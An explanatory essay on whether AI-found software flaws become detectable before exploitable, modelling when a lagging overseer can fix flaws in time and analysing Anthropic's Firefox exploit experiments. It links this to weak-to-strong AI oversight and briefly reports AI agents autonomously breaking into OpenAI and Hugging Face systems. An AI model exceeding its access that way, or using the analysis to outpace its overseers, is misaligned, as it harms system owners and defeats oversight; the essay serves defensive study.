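# Whether security flaws become detectable before they become exploitable as capability grows

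## What it means for a flaw to be detectable before it is exploitable

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a system that someone could use to make it do what its owners forbid. Defenders and attackers search software for the same flaws, defenders to fix them and attackers to use them. AI models now do much of this searching for both sides. Some plans for keeping advanced AI under control assume that an overseer, meaning whoever searches a system for flaws in order to have them fixed, will spot a danger before a somewhat more capable adversary can use it to cause harm. Software security offers the largest body of evidence on whether this is true.

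Suppose a bank's website has a flaw that would let a visitor read other customers' accounts. The bank checks its code with last year's best AI model, and a criminal has this year's. The assumption is that the flaw is easier to find than to exploit, by a wide enough margin that last year's model finds it and the bank fixes it before the criminal's model can exploit it. If the margin is too small, the bank either misses the flaw or finds it with too little time to fix it.

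### The life of a flaw

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) describes the states a flaw can pass through. It is born when the faulty product goes into use. Someone then discovers it and discloses it to others. After that, in any order, the maker may correct it, the wider public may hear of it, and someone may script it, which means packaging the attack so that people with little skill can carry it out. The flaw dies when too few vulnerable systems remain for it to matter, which can take years. In one of the paper's cases, a flaw in a program supplied with web servers was disclosed in February 1996, and a correction came out within weeks. Reported break-ins rose sharply only that August, after the first script appeared, and continued until November 1998.

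*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a more recent pair of flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that had been in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, for more than a decade. A developer noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024 while fixing something else, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026). The security team could imagine an attack but found no concrete way to carry one out. Every candidate fix also had a drawback, such as breaking other people's software, and work on the problem stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that an outsider could use the flaw to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day.

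The maintainers kept these reports secret while they prepared a fix, which they planned to release on 22 October. Word of the flaws began to spread online on 20 October, and they released the fix a day early, on the 21st, 71 days after the August reports. Poireault (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* that Amazon detected an attempted attack four days before the disclosure. Whittaker's explanation is that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The fix protects only the machines on which someone installs it, and Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, cites an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that roughly half of the vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a fix. Within a week of the release, attackers had broken into 24 firewalls and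 a network linked to the US government, as Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*.

Security practitioners name flaws by their place in this sequence. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix yet, usually because the software's maker does not know of it. An n-day is a publicly known flaw with a fix that many users have not yet installed. The PHP flaw was a zero-day until 21 October 2026 and an n-day from then on. It was an unusual zero-day because its makers had known something of it for two years.

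cPanel, a program for managing web hosting, had a more typical zero-day. A hosting company saw attempts to exploit it on 23 February 2026, about 64 days before cPanel's public advisory, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). An industry source told the same outlet that cPanel itself had heard of the flaw about two weeks before the advisory. If both dates are right, attackers had a start of some seven weeks on the maker. With an n-day the attackers start from the announcement. When WordPress, a program for running websites, released an emergency fix on 17 July 2026, attackers were using the flaw roughly 90 minutes later, as UT Austin RSOC describes in *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

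Few flaws have a history as well documented as PHP's. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) collected the open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They could date the public disclosure for 98% of them, but they found a dated fix for only 15.7% and a discovery date for 9.6%. Nearly all of those discovery dates record when one software distributor learned of the flaw. No record showed when someone reported the flaw to the software's maker or when the flaw entered the code, and the date a fix reached the machines that needed it is private to each organisation. Most of the exploitation dates are the days a catalogue listed the flaw, so the attacks began earlier. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also warn against averaging zero-days and n-days together. The exploit precedes the fix in a zero-day attack and follows it in an n-day attack, so the intervals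 have opposite signs and a combined mean doesn't describe either kind of attack.

### Detecting, reproducing, crashing, exploiting

Here, detecting a flaw means finding it and recognising that it endangers security. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw to cause harm, such as by running the attacker's own code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes discovering flaws from developing exploits, and notes that an attacker starting from nothing has to do both.

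Two other tasks are easy to confuse with detection because common tests of AI models measure them. One is reproducing a known flaw. In CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 past vulnerabilities, the model receives a description of the flaw and has to produce an input that crashes the program. Because the model is told about the flaw, a high score shows little about whether it would have noticed the flaw unprompted. ExploitGym also provides a description, but the model has to go beyond a crash and gain the ability to run its own code.

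The other task is triggering a crash of any kind. Anthropic reported that leading models could crash the CyberGym programs more than 95% of the time when the crash did not have to come from the flaw described. A crash proves that something is wrong, but not that an attacker could gain anything by it, and programs contain many mistakes that nobody could exploit. A searcher that reports every mistake has not identified which ones are dangerous.

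The PHP case shows why it is hard to decide how much recognition should count as detection. In 2024 the team had found the mistake and suspected it was dangerous. If that was detection, it came about two years before anyone is known to have had a working exploit. Under a stricter definition, the team only had a suspicion in 2024, and detection came in August 2026, when Calif's report arrived with a demonstrated attack, which leaves no gap between detecting the flaw and exploiting it. The choice of definition matters in practice because an overseer who will act only on a working exploit has to be as capable as the attacker, whatever the flaw.

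### The weak claim

A flaw's detection threshold is the lowest capability at which a searcher reliably detects it. Its exploitation threshold is the lowest capability at which someone can find it and build a working exploit for it. The weak claim is that a flaw's detection threshold is never higher than its exploitation threshold.

Put that way, the claim is nearly true by definition, because anyone who finds a flaw and then builds an exploit has already detected the flaw. A defender with the same skill could have found it too. Let *D* be the first month in which the best AI models can detect a certain flaw, and *B* the first month in which they can build an exploit for it once somebody has pointed it out. An attacker working alone needs both abilities, so the month of exploitation, *E*, is the later of *D* and *B* and cannot come before *D*.

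The argument assumes that an attacker must find a flaw and recognise it as one before exploiting it, but a search process can exploit a flaw without recognising it. For example, a program that learns a video game by trial and error, and is rewarded for its score, may find a series of moves that triggers a mistake in the scoring. It then repeats the moves because they raise its score, although nothing in the program marks them as exploiting a mistake. A program of the same ability, asked to list the faults in the game, may list none. Exploitation would then have come before the only kind of detection that would help an overseer.

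An attacker may also learn of a flaw from someone else. Arbaugh and his co-authors wrote of "script kiddies", inexperienced intruders who run other people's attack tools, and in their web-server case the vast majority of reported break-ins came after the script appeared. Such people could not have found the flaw or built the exploit. Attackers can also learn of a flaw from a leak or from a fix, because comparing the repaired program with the old one shows where the mistake was. In the PHP case, Greig reports, one company published software containing the fix some hours before everyone else could install it, and the PHP Foundation complained that any attacker could now study it. An attacker who knows where to look needs only the ability to build the exploit, which arrives in month *B*, and *B* may well come before *D*. Someone must have detected the flaw first, but it need not have been the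 overseer.

The word "reliably" also leaves a smaller gap. An overseer has to find a flaw dependably, since missing it once may be enough for an attack to succeed, whereas an attacker needs to succeed only once, and many may be trying. With some luck, attackers as a group can exploit a flaw that no single searcher of their ability would detect on most attempts.

### The strong claim

Even where the weak claim holds, it does little for an overseer who is less capable than the attacker. It allows a flaw to become detectable and exploitable at the same level of capability. In that case, an overseer exactly as capable as the attacker detects the flaw when the attacker can first exploit it, before there has been time to repair it. A weaker overseer detects it later. Weaker overseers need the strong claim to hold, which is that detection comes before exploitation by a margin large enough to cover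 both their lag in capability and the time a repair takes.

To say how large, it is convenient to measure capability in months of progress by the best AI models. A searcher with a capability of 12 is as able as the best models were in month 12. The window is the exploitation threshold minus the detection threshold, *E* − *D*. The overseer's lag, *L*, is the number of months by which the overseer's capability trails that of the strongest attacker. Repair time, *R*, runs from detecting the flaw until the fix is installed where it matters. Assume for now that the strongest attacker has the best model there is. Then:

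1. The attacker can exploit the flaw from month *E*.
2. The overseer in any given month is as capable as the attacker was *L* months before, and so reaches the detection threshold in month *D* + *L*.
3. The repair takes a further *R* months, which puts the fix in place in month *D* + *L* + *R*.
4. The overseer succeeds only if the fix is in place before the attack becomes possible, that is, if *D* + *L* + *R* < *E*.
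5. Subtracting *D* and *L* and *R* in turn from both sides gives the condition in its useful form:

**window > overseer's lag + repair time**

Suppose, hypothetically, that the best models can detect a flaw from month 10 and exploit it from month 15, and that a repair takes 2 months. An overseer with a 2-month lag detects the flaw in month 12 and fixes it by month 14, one month before attacks become possible. An overseer with a 4-month lag detects it in month 14 and fixes it by month 16, one month after attacks become possible. In both cases, the flaw was detectable 5 months before it was exploitable.

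The lag can also be negative, if the overseer gets the best models before attackers do. An overseer with a 3-month head start and a 2-month repair time succeeds even against a flaw whose window is zero. An overseer who is ahead can therefore succeed even if the strong claim is false, but one who trails needs a window.

The derivation assumes that the flawed code is already in use when the overseer becomes able to detect the flaw, and that each side searches as soon as it can. With new code, however, an overseer who is already past the detection threshold can check a program before anyone runs it, and attackers can't exploit a mistake that is fixed before release. If the overseer is still below the threshold and attackers are already above theirs, the program is open to attack from its first day.

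Another assumption is that AI progress is steady. The window and the lag are measured in months of progress, but repairs take calendar time. If the pace of progress doubles, a repair that takes 2 calendar months takes 4 months of progress. The overseer in the example, with a lag of 2 and a month to spare, would then need a window of more than 6 and would miss it by a month.

A single scale of capability is a simplification, because finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills that need not grow together. For example, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, stood about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests, which mostly measure the building of exploits. Epoch AI could not tell how far it had advanced in finding flaws. The model's users reported many more flaws, but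 they had also spent far more on looking, and earlier models might have found the same ones for the same money. A jump in exploitation alone brings *B* forward and leaves *D* about where it was, which narrows the window. An attacker working alone must still find a flaw before exploiting it, so for that attacker the window cannot shrink below zero. The thresholds are best treated as rough positions that shift with the task and the budget, since a weaker model that searches the same code many times may detect what a stronger one would find on the first reading.

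Plans for AI oversight rely on the strong claim wherever a weaker but more trusted model has to catch what a stronger one might do. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe an approach at Google DeepMind that uses AI systems to help oversee AI and depends on capability growing without large jumps. They expect oversight to become harder as the capability gap (the lag in the inequality) widens, and they warn that faster progress could leave very little calendar time to notice a problem and react.

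## Three answers and the reasons behind them

Attackers and overseers search software with much the same tools, so better tools help both. People in the field disagree about which side they help more. One answer is that overseers gain, because a flaw is easier to detect than to exploit. Another is that attackers can gain, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the overseer missed. A third is that whether detection comes before exploitation matters less than how fast fixes reach vulnerable machines and who gets the best tools. Few people hold any of these answers without reservations, and some, such as the security writer Bruce Schneier, have made arguments for more than one.

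### Detection comes first

An attacker who has found a flaw may still have most of the work to do. In March 2026 Anthropic described a project with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for flaws and then tried to exploit them. The model found many flaws but exploited almost none of them. Anthropic estimated that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as building an exploit for it, and concluded that defenders had the advantage.

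Part of the reason is that Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a compartment that limits what an attack can reach, so an attacker usually has to combine a flaw in the code that displays pages with another in the sandbox. An overseer can break the attack by fixing either flaw, without knowing how an attacker would combine them. The few exploits that Opus 4.6 built worked only in a test version without the sandbox.

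That cost gap applied to one model at one time. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to last long. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's next model exploited the same kind of Firefox flaw far more often. Other arguments for the overseer do not depend on this gap.

One reason is that overseers can see their own systems from the inside. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* (2026) lists direct access to the code as one of two structural advantages that defenders have. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives a small example in *The Defender's Window* (August 2026), where he describes asking a publicly available model to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, many of them probably harmless on their own, and then spent an hour fixing them through the control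 panels of his hosting accounts, which an outsider could not have opened. The advantage is smaller for software like Firefox, whose source code is public, because attackers can read it too. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), expects AI models to become able to find flaws in commercial products from a shipped copy, without the source.

Overseers can also run many searches at once. Carlini and colleagues ran about a thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for under $20,000 in total. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) explains why this could reduce attackers' advantage. Automated tools used to miss flaws that a skilled person could find by reading the code. An attacker could have an expert search for months for one such flaw, but no software maker could afford to search every part of a program that thoroughly.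 If a model reads as well as the expert and costs little, the maker can search everything. On this argument, the flaws are finite and overseers can eventually find them all, a claim that The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) attributes to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer.

Mozilla's argument depends on programs staying simple enough for people to reason about. Mozilla concedes that code written with AI might become too complicated for people to understand, in which case flaws could become more complex as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Attackers can also run many searches at once, so parallel search gives overseers an advantage only if they outspend attackers or divide the work better.

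Overseers can divide the work more easily than attackers because one fix protects everyone who installs it. Schneier points out that overseers can pool their findings and so share the work of searching, and Brockman asks AI companies, security firms and software maintainers to do this. Schneier also notes that attackers benefit from scale, since they can use one flaw in a popular product against many targets.

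Carlini and colleagues point to fuzzers, tools that feed programs random input and watch for crashes, as a precedent. When fuzzers first came into large-scale use, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster, and they did. But fuzzers later became a standard tool of defence, and the OSS-Fuzz project now uses them to check important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same course, with most flaws eventually fixed before new code is released. They expect a rough transition, in which attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly. The precedent is weakened by the fact that a fuzzer only produces a crash, and a person must work out whether an attacker could use it. Some AI models can build the exploit as well, which, as Schneier observes, lets unsophisticated attackers do things they do not understand.

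Brockman mainly argues that organisations should find and fix their flaws before models that anyone can download catch up with OpenAI's strongest security models. He wrote after AI agents, acting on their own, had broken into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been giving its strongest security models only to trusted defenders, and downloadable models were a few months behind. Brockman calls this interval the defender's window. It is the overseer's head start, not the window in the inequality above. In the longer run, he expects models to write safer code and to prove mathematically that programs are secure, which people have found too laborious to do for most software.

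Of these arguments, only the cost gap bears directly on the strong claim that a flaw becomes detectable well before it becomes exploitable. Brockman's head start gives the overseer a new capability before attackers have it, and access to source code lets an overseer detect flaws at a lower capability level than an outsider could. Both would help even if flaws became detectable and exploitable at the same capability level.

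### Exploitation can come first

Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), gives the classic argument that attackers have the advantage. He imagines a large program with 1,000,000 mistakes, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, can test for 1,000 hours a year, so he finds one mistake in the first year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, a large staff and 10,000,000 hours of testing a year. Anderson says that Brian finds 100,000 mistakes, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. But Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy, so under Anderson's assumptions he finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total. The correction strengthens the argument, because it leaves Brian only a 1% chance of knowing about the mistake that Paddy will use.

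Anderson considers several things that might reduce Paddy's advantage over Brian. If only 1% of the mistakes endanger security, Paddy needs 100 helpers, but he still does far less work than Brian. A better compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, might remove a whole class of flaws. Engineers could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough to check completely. Anderson doubts that software makers will do this soon, because it would make work harder for the developers they want to attract.

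Secrecy makes the imbalance worse. Overseers usually have to publish a fix, which attackers can study, but an attacker who finds a flaw has strong reason to keep it secret. Anderson argues that governments have similar incentives. An American intelligence agency that reports a flaw in Windows protects 250 million Americans, but if it keeps quiet it can spy on 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. It also gets credit for operations that succeed, while it may never learn of attacks on Americans through the same flaw.

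Some flaws also go unrecognised for a long time. Carlini and colleagues describe one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, began as a harmless mistake in 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when someone reorganised the code around it. Every reviewer and fuzzer then missed it for 16 years. Sometimes an overseer reads the faulty line and sees nothing wrong, because they do not know that kind of mistake is dangerous. Whoever first understands the danger can then search many old programs for it. These cases show that heavily checked code can still contain many flaws for a better searcher to find. As far as anyone knows, attackers missed these flaws too, so the cases do not show that attackers found them first.

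The most developed case against relying on detection comes from Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which he presented at a workshop in 2004 and published in 2005. He asks whether someone who finds a flaw should report it at all. If the finder reports it, the maker publishes a fix, attackers learn of the flaw, and those who are slow to install the fix suffer a wave of public attacks. If the finder keeps quiet, there may be no attacks. The risk is that an attacker finds the flaw independently, uses it in secret for a while, and sets off the same public wave when it eventually comes to light. Rescorla assumes, in favour of reporting, that anyone who rediscovers the flaw is an attacker. Reporting then reduces the expected harm only if

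**chance of rediscovery × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks**

For example, if the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery is above 80%. Rescorla thought the secret attacks would usually do less damage, because an attacker who uses a flaw widely will be noticed.

He then argued that the chance of rediscovery was low. Different researchers look at different parts of a program, so he assumed that they find its flaws in random order. If there were few flaws, the rate of new finds should fall as people found them. He looked for such a fall in four operating systems and in flaws grouped by the year they entered the code, and found little sign of one. That suggested there were so many flaws that a researcher and an attacker would seldom find the same one. Even if attackers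 would eventually find every flaw, Rescorla counted the delay as a benefit, since people prefer to bear a given loss later. In his main estimate, an attacker's discovery would have to cause losses 12% to 52% greater than an open report would for reporting to be worthwhile, depending on how strongly people prefer to postpone losses.

Rescorla concluded that an overseer who finds flaws rarely takes anything away from attackers and often helps them. He did not claim that attackers exploit flaws before anyone can detect them. He limited his conclusion to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw. Research into new kinds of flaw, or into finding flaws automatically, might still be worthwhile.

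Rescorla's critics mostly attacked the assumption that flaws are found in random order. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a cryptography mailing list thread named after the paper, Simon (2004) objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same flaws he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that how often people independently rediscover flaws was an open question that needed more study. Arnold Reinhold, whom Rescorla (2004) quotes in another message, added that the most dangerous attackers, such as hostile governments, were probably saving up flaws for later use. An attacker who uses a flaw sparingly may escape notice for much longer than Rescorla assumed, which makes leaving the flaw unreported more harmful.

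In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment tested Rescorla's assumption that rediscovery is rare. He checked Microsoft's security bulletins and found that independent finders had reported the same flaw often enough to matter. He also dated the flaws in one version of OpenBSD more carefully than Rescorla's data allowed. Two statistical models suggested that people were depleting the stock of flaws, although he accepted that a model without depletion might fit as well. In 2006, Ozment and Stuart Schechter used more data and found a slower decline that began later. Rescorla's conclusion depends on rediscovery being rare, so it is weakest for programs that many people search in similar ways.

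### Repair and access matter more than order

Attackers can still exploit a flaw that someone has found but not fixed. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) agreed with Mozilla's announcement that defenders could finally win, provided they could write fixes and get them to users quickly. His longer essay explains why this is hard. Writing a fix requires a broader understanding of the program than spotting the mistake, because a fix can break something else. Large organisations test updates before installing them, because a faulty update can stop their work. Many internet-connected devices have no security team behind them, and some cannot be updated at all.

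People who expect overseers to gain report the same difficulty. At the time of Carlini and colleagues' April report, fewer than 1% of the possible flaws that Mythos Preview had found had been fixed, partly because people had to check each report before sending it to the maintainers. When OpenAI searched its own systems, it discovered that some fixes its engineers had accepted into the code had not reached all the machines that needed them. Brockman says OpenAI wants to shorten the process from finding a flaw to installing a fix, rather than produce more findings for people to check. Anderson anticipated the problem in 2001, joking that Brian would send Microsoft so many reports that it would stop reading them.

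Rescorla's inequality also depends on patching. If most users installed fixes automatically, a public report would lead to few attacks, and reporting would be worthwhile even when rediscovery is unlikely. He therefore recommended faster patching as well as less searching for flaws.

Access to the best tools can matter as much as the speed of repair. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave their strongest security models to selected defenders first, but this head start may be too short on its own. If downloadable models are 4 months behind and a repair takes 6 months, the overseer also needs a window of more than 2 months between a flaw becoming detectable and becoming exploitable. No window is long enough for a device that nobody can update, so its owner can only replace it, disconnect it or block attacks before they reach it.

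Which threshold comes first could still determine the outcome in many cases. If the window between the two thresholds is a few weeks for most flaws, the outcome depends on repair time and access. If it is often a year or more, even a slow overseer with an older model has time to act.

### A model in which both sides gain in turn

A simple model shows how the arguments for the overseer and for the attacker can both be right at different levels of capability. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. An attacker finds each of them with chance *p*, and an overseer finds each with chance *q*. Suppose also that whether one side finds a flaw has no bearing on whether the other does, that the overseer fixes everything it finds in time, and that the attacker can exploit everything it finds. The attacker gains only from flaws that it finds and the overseer misses. The chance of this for any one flaw is *p*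 × (1 − *q*), so the attacker can expect to hold

***N*·*p*·(1 − *q*)**

usable flaws. With 100 flaws and two equally capable sides, the flaws divide as follows.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker alone finds | Overseer alone finds | Both find | Neither finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 1 |

When both sides are weak, they rarely find the same flaws. As both improve, the number of flaws that only the attacker has found grows from 9 to 25. Beyond that point, the overseer finds so many of the flaws that this number falls back to 9. It would be zero if both found everything. Whether better tools seem to help or hurt attackers therefore depends on which half of this process someone observes.

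Even a small stock may be enough for an attacker who needs only one flaw. With *p* = *q* = 0.99, the attacker expects to hold about one flaw out of 100 and has about a 63% chance of holding at least one.

An overseer that is always weaker than the attacker does less well. If its chance of finding a flaw is 80% of the attacker's (*q* = 0.8*p*), the attacker's stock peaks at about 31, when *p* is 0.625, and is still 20 when the attacker finds every flaw. If its chance is at most half the attacker's, the stock never falls as capability grows.

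A constant ratio is a harsh assumption because it means the weaker overseer never catches up. In the previous section, the lag was measured in months instead. Suppose the attacker's chance of finding a flaw rises by 5 percentage points a month and the overseer is 4 months behind. The attacker's stock then peaks at 36, falls to 20 when the attacker finds everything, and reaches zero 4 months later, when the overseer also finds everything. This is close to what Mozilla hopes for, but it requires programmers to stop adding new flaws faster than the overseer can remove them.

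Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, derive the same result in different notation. They measure effort by the number of flaws each side can expect to find, *A* for the attacker and *D* for the defender, so *p* is *A*/*N* and *q* is *D*/*N*. They call the early phase gap exploitation, because the attacker benefits from places the defender has not covered, and the later phase defensive saturation. They compare this shift to a country building a wall along its border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so doubling its length much more than doubles its value. In their view, Rescorla's pessimism fits low levels of effort, and enough further effort would favour defence.

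The pattern does not hold for every kind of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce it:

- Full coverage of a point by the defender makes attacks there fail.
- The defender can eventually cover every point.
- At some lower level of effort, the attacker can get through somewhere.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors crowded around a ship get in each other's way, so larger arsenals on both sides favour the attacker. In software, the first condition is the doubtful one, because it assumes that finding a flaw means closing it.

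To include slow repair in the model, let *s* be the share of the overseer's finds that it fixes in time. If the other finds stay secret, the attacker holds *N*·*p*·(1 − *s*·*q*) flaws, so an overseer that finds everything but fixes half in time does no better than one that finds half and fixes all of those in time. If the attacker learns of every flaw the overseer reports, it also gains those not fixed in time, for a total of *N*·[*p*·(1 − *q*) + *q*·(1 − *s*)]. Without the overseer's search, the attacker would hold *N*·*p*. The search therefore reduces the attacker's total only if *p* > 1 − *s*, that is, if the attacker's chance of finding a flaw exceeds the share of the overseer's finds that are not fixed in time.

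If half the fixes come late and the overseer and attacker each find 10% of 100 flaws, the overseer's search raises the attacker's total from 10 to 14, as Rescorla feared. If each finds 90%, the search cuts the attacker's total from 90 to 54. Better tools can therefore make a harmful search useful, even if repair gets no faster.

The model also assumes that the attacker can exploit every flaw it finds. If it can exploit only a fraction of them, its stock of usable flaws shrinks in proportion. Anthropic's cost gap matters here because Opus 4.6 could find flaws in Firefox but exploit hardly any of them. An attacker using it would have held very few usable flaws, however many the overseer missed.

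### Whether both sides find the same flaws

The figures above depend heavily on the assumption that the two sides find flaws independently. Suppose instead that every searcher finds flaws in the same order, from easiest to hardest. An overseer as capable as the attacker then finds everything the attacker finds, so the attacker's private stock is zero at every level of capability. An overseer that finds 80% as many flaws misses only the hardest fifth of the attacker's finds. The thresholds in the previous section describe this case, in which any searcher above a flaw's detection threshold finds it. At the other extreme, the two sides might find entirely different flaws. If each side finds half of 100 flaws, the attacker's private stock could range from 0 to 50, and it would average 25 if they found flaws independently.

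Differences in difficulty alone can make the two sides find many of the same flaws. Suppose that 50 of the flaws are easy, so that each side finds each of them with chance 0.9, and 50 are hard, with chance 0.1. Each side still finds half of the flaws on average, but only the attacker finds about 4.5 of the easy flaws and 4.5 of the hard ones, 9 in all instead of 25. Real flaws differ in difficulty, so assuming strict independence probably overstates how many flaws only the attacker finds when the two sides search in similar ways.

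Ozment gives further reasons to expect searchers to find the same flaws. They use similar tools and concentrate on the small part of a program that matters most for security. Many people look for a newly discovered kind of flaw in the same popular products, and when someone finds that a type of program is a promising target, they all turn to it. In three months of 2004, for example, people published 22 flaws in software for displaying images.

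AI models may increase the overlap, since many searchers use the same few models. Carlini and colleagues told each copy of Mythos Preview to focus on a different file to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. OpenAI identified 37% of the findings in its own search as duplicates. Neither fact settles whether attackers and defenders would find the same flaws, because the duplicates came from one organisation searching its own systems, and attackers may use different models, instructions and budgets. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimised tools might find more of the same flaws than people do, and they showed that this would favour the defender. Semgrep, a company that sells tools for finding flaws, considers the question open. Its *Mythos* (2026) points out that if different searchers' models do not all find the same flaws, an attacker needs only one that the others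 missed.

Attackers can also avoid overlap on purpose. An attacker who knows which model an overseer uses can run the same model, set aside the flaws that turn up, and look for others. Overlap from everyone using popular tools would then protect much better against careless attackers than against patient ones.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence can answer:

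- **Does finding stay ahead of exploiting as models improve?** Anthropic's case for the defender in March 2026 rested on a gap that Anthropic itself expected to close.
- **Can a weaker searcher detect the flaws that a stronger one exploits?** If flaws have a common order of difficulty, a slightly weaker overseer misses only the hardest. If different models notice different things, it may miss easy ones as well.
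- **How often do independent searchers find the same flaw, and how long do attackers keep their finds secret?** Rescorla's argument fails if rediscovery is common, and it loses much of its force if attackers can use a flaw for years without anyone noticing.
- **Is the supply of flaws running out?** Mozilla's optimism requires overseers to remove flaws faster than programmers add them.
- **Do fixes arrive before attacks?** If most do not, finding more flaws may help attackers, unless they would have found those flaws anyway.
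- **Who gets the best tools first, and for how long?** Brockman's plan requires a head start longer than the time it takes to repair what overseers find.

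## Whether AI models find flaws before they can exploit them

Anthropic's claim that defenders had the advantage came from an experiment on one browser early in 2026. Repeating part of the experiment with a stronger model a few weeks later gave a very different result.

### The Firefox experiment

By late 2025 Anthropic's models could solve nearly every task in CyberGym, the test built from past vulnerabilities, so the company turned to Firefox as a harder test. Its researchers first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox flaws. The model did this well, but it may have read about some of them in training. They then had it search the current version, where any flaw it reported would be new. After twenty minutes it reported its first flaw, in the engine that runs JavaScript, the language of programs in web pages. While people checked and filed that report, the model produced 50 more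 inputs that caused crashes.

Over two weeks, the model searched nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic filed 112 reports, which yielded 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox in 2025.

All 112 reports described real mistakes, according to Carlini and colleagues. A standard tool can confirm that a program has misused its memory, so false positives (reports of a flaw where there is none) are unlikely. But Anthropic was not sure which of the crashes it had found endangered security, and Mozilla asked for all of them in bulk. The model found the mistakes, but detection also requires recognising which ones endanger security, and Mozilla's engineers did a good part of that.

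Anthropic then gave the model the flaws it had reported and asked for an exploit for each. To succeed, the model had to read and write a file on the target machine, as an attacker would. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced 2 exploits. Both worked only in a test version of the browser that lacked the sandbox and some other defences.

The experiment's results for finding flaws and for exploiting them are hard to compare, because Anthropic could count the failed exploit attempts but nobody knows how many flaws the search missed. The search probably missed many, since Mozilla later fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

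Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the same exploit task in the same weakened setting, and it built 181 working exploits. In 29 more attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, a step short of running its own code.

These figures count attempts, and most of the successes came from very few flaws. *Firefox 147*, a web summary of Anthropic's technical report on the model, reports that without the two flaws that were easiest to exploit, the model ran its own code in 4.4% of attempts and had at least partial success in 85.2%. Across the whole test, Opus 4.6 ran its own code through one flaw and Mythos Preview through four, so the rise from 2 to 181 successes is a rise from one to four when counted by flaw.

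flyingpenguin's blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objects that the target was only the JavaScript engine, and that Mythos Preview started from 50 kinds of crash that Opus 4.6 had already found. The first objection limits what the test shows about attacks on real browsers. The second is less of a problem here, because giving both models the same flaws makes their exploit results comparable.

### How wide the window was

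An overseer succeeds if the window is longer than its lag plus its repair time. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 found Firefox flaws that it did not exploit but Mythos Preview did. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months later, on 7 April. If the window was two months, Mozilla had enough time. Its lag was zero because Anthropic was searching with its best released model, and most of the fixes went out in Firefox 148 in February. An overseer would have been too late if it needed three months to install a fix, or if it needed one month but used a model two months behind.

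The dates of the two models give only a rough estimate of the window. Opus 4.6 is the first model known to have found these flaws, but Anthropic did not report running the same search with older models. If Opus 4.5, from November 2025, could also have found them, the window was more than four months. It could also have been a few weeks, because Mythos Preview existed before its announcement and a model between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview might have been able to build the same exploits.

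Progress was also unusually uneven that spring. Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen tests, put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (90% confidence interval of 1 to 5 months). If Opus 4.6 was close to the trend and progress had stayed on it, Mythos Preview's level of skill would have arrived about nine months after Opus 4.6 instead of two. Planners who treat two months as typical may therefore be too pessimistic, but any who had counted on nine would have been unprepared in April.

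Most of the flaws in the test went unexploited by either model. For those, the window between finding a flaw and being able to exploit it was longer than two months, or it may never close, since some crashes can't be exploited.

The choice of flaws also favours detection, because the test included only flaws that Opus 4.6 could find and left out any that only a stronger model would notice. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited new flaws in every major browser. If no earlier model could have detected some of these flaws, they became detectable and exploitable with the same model.

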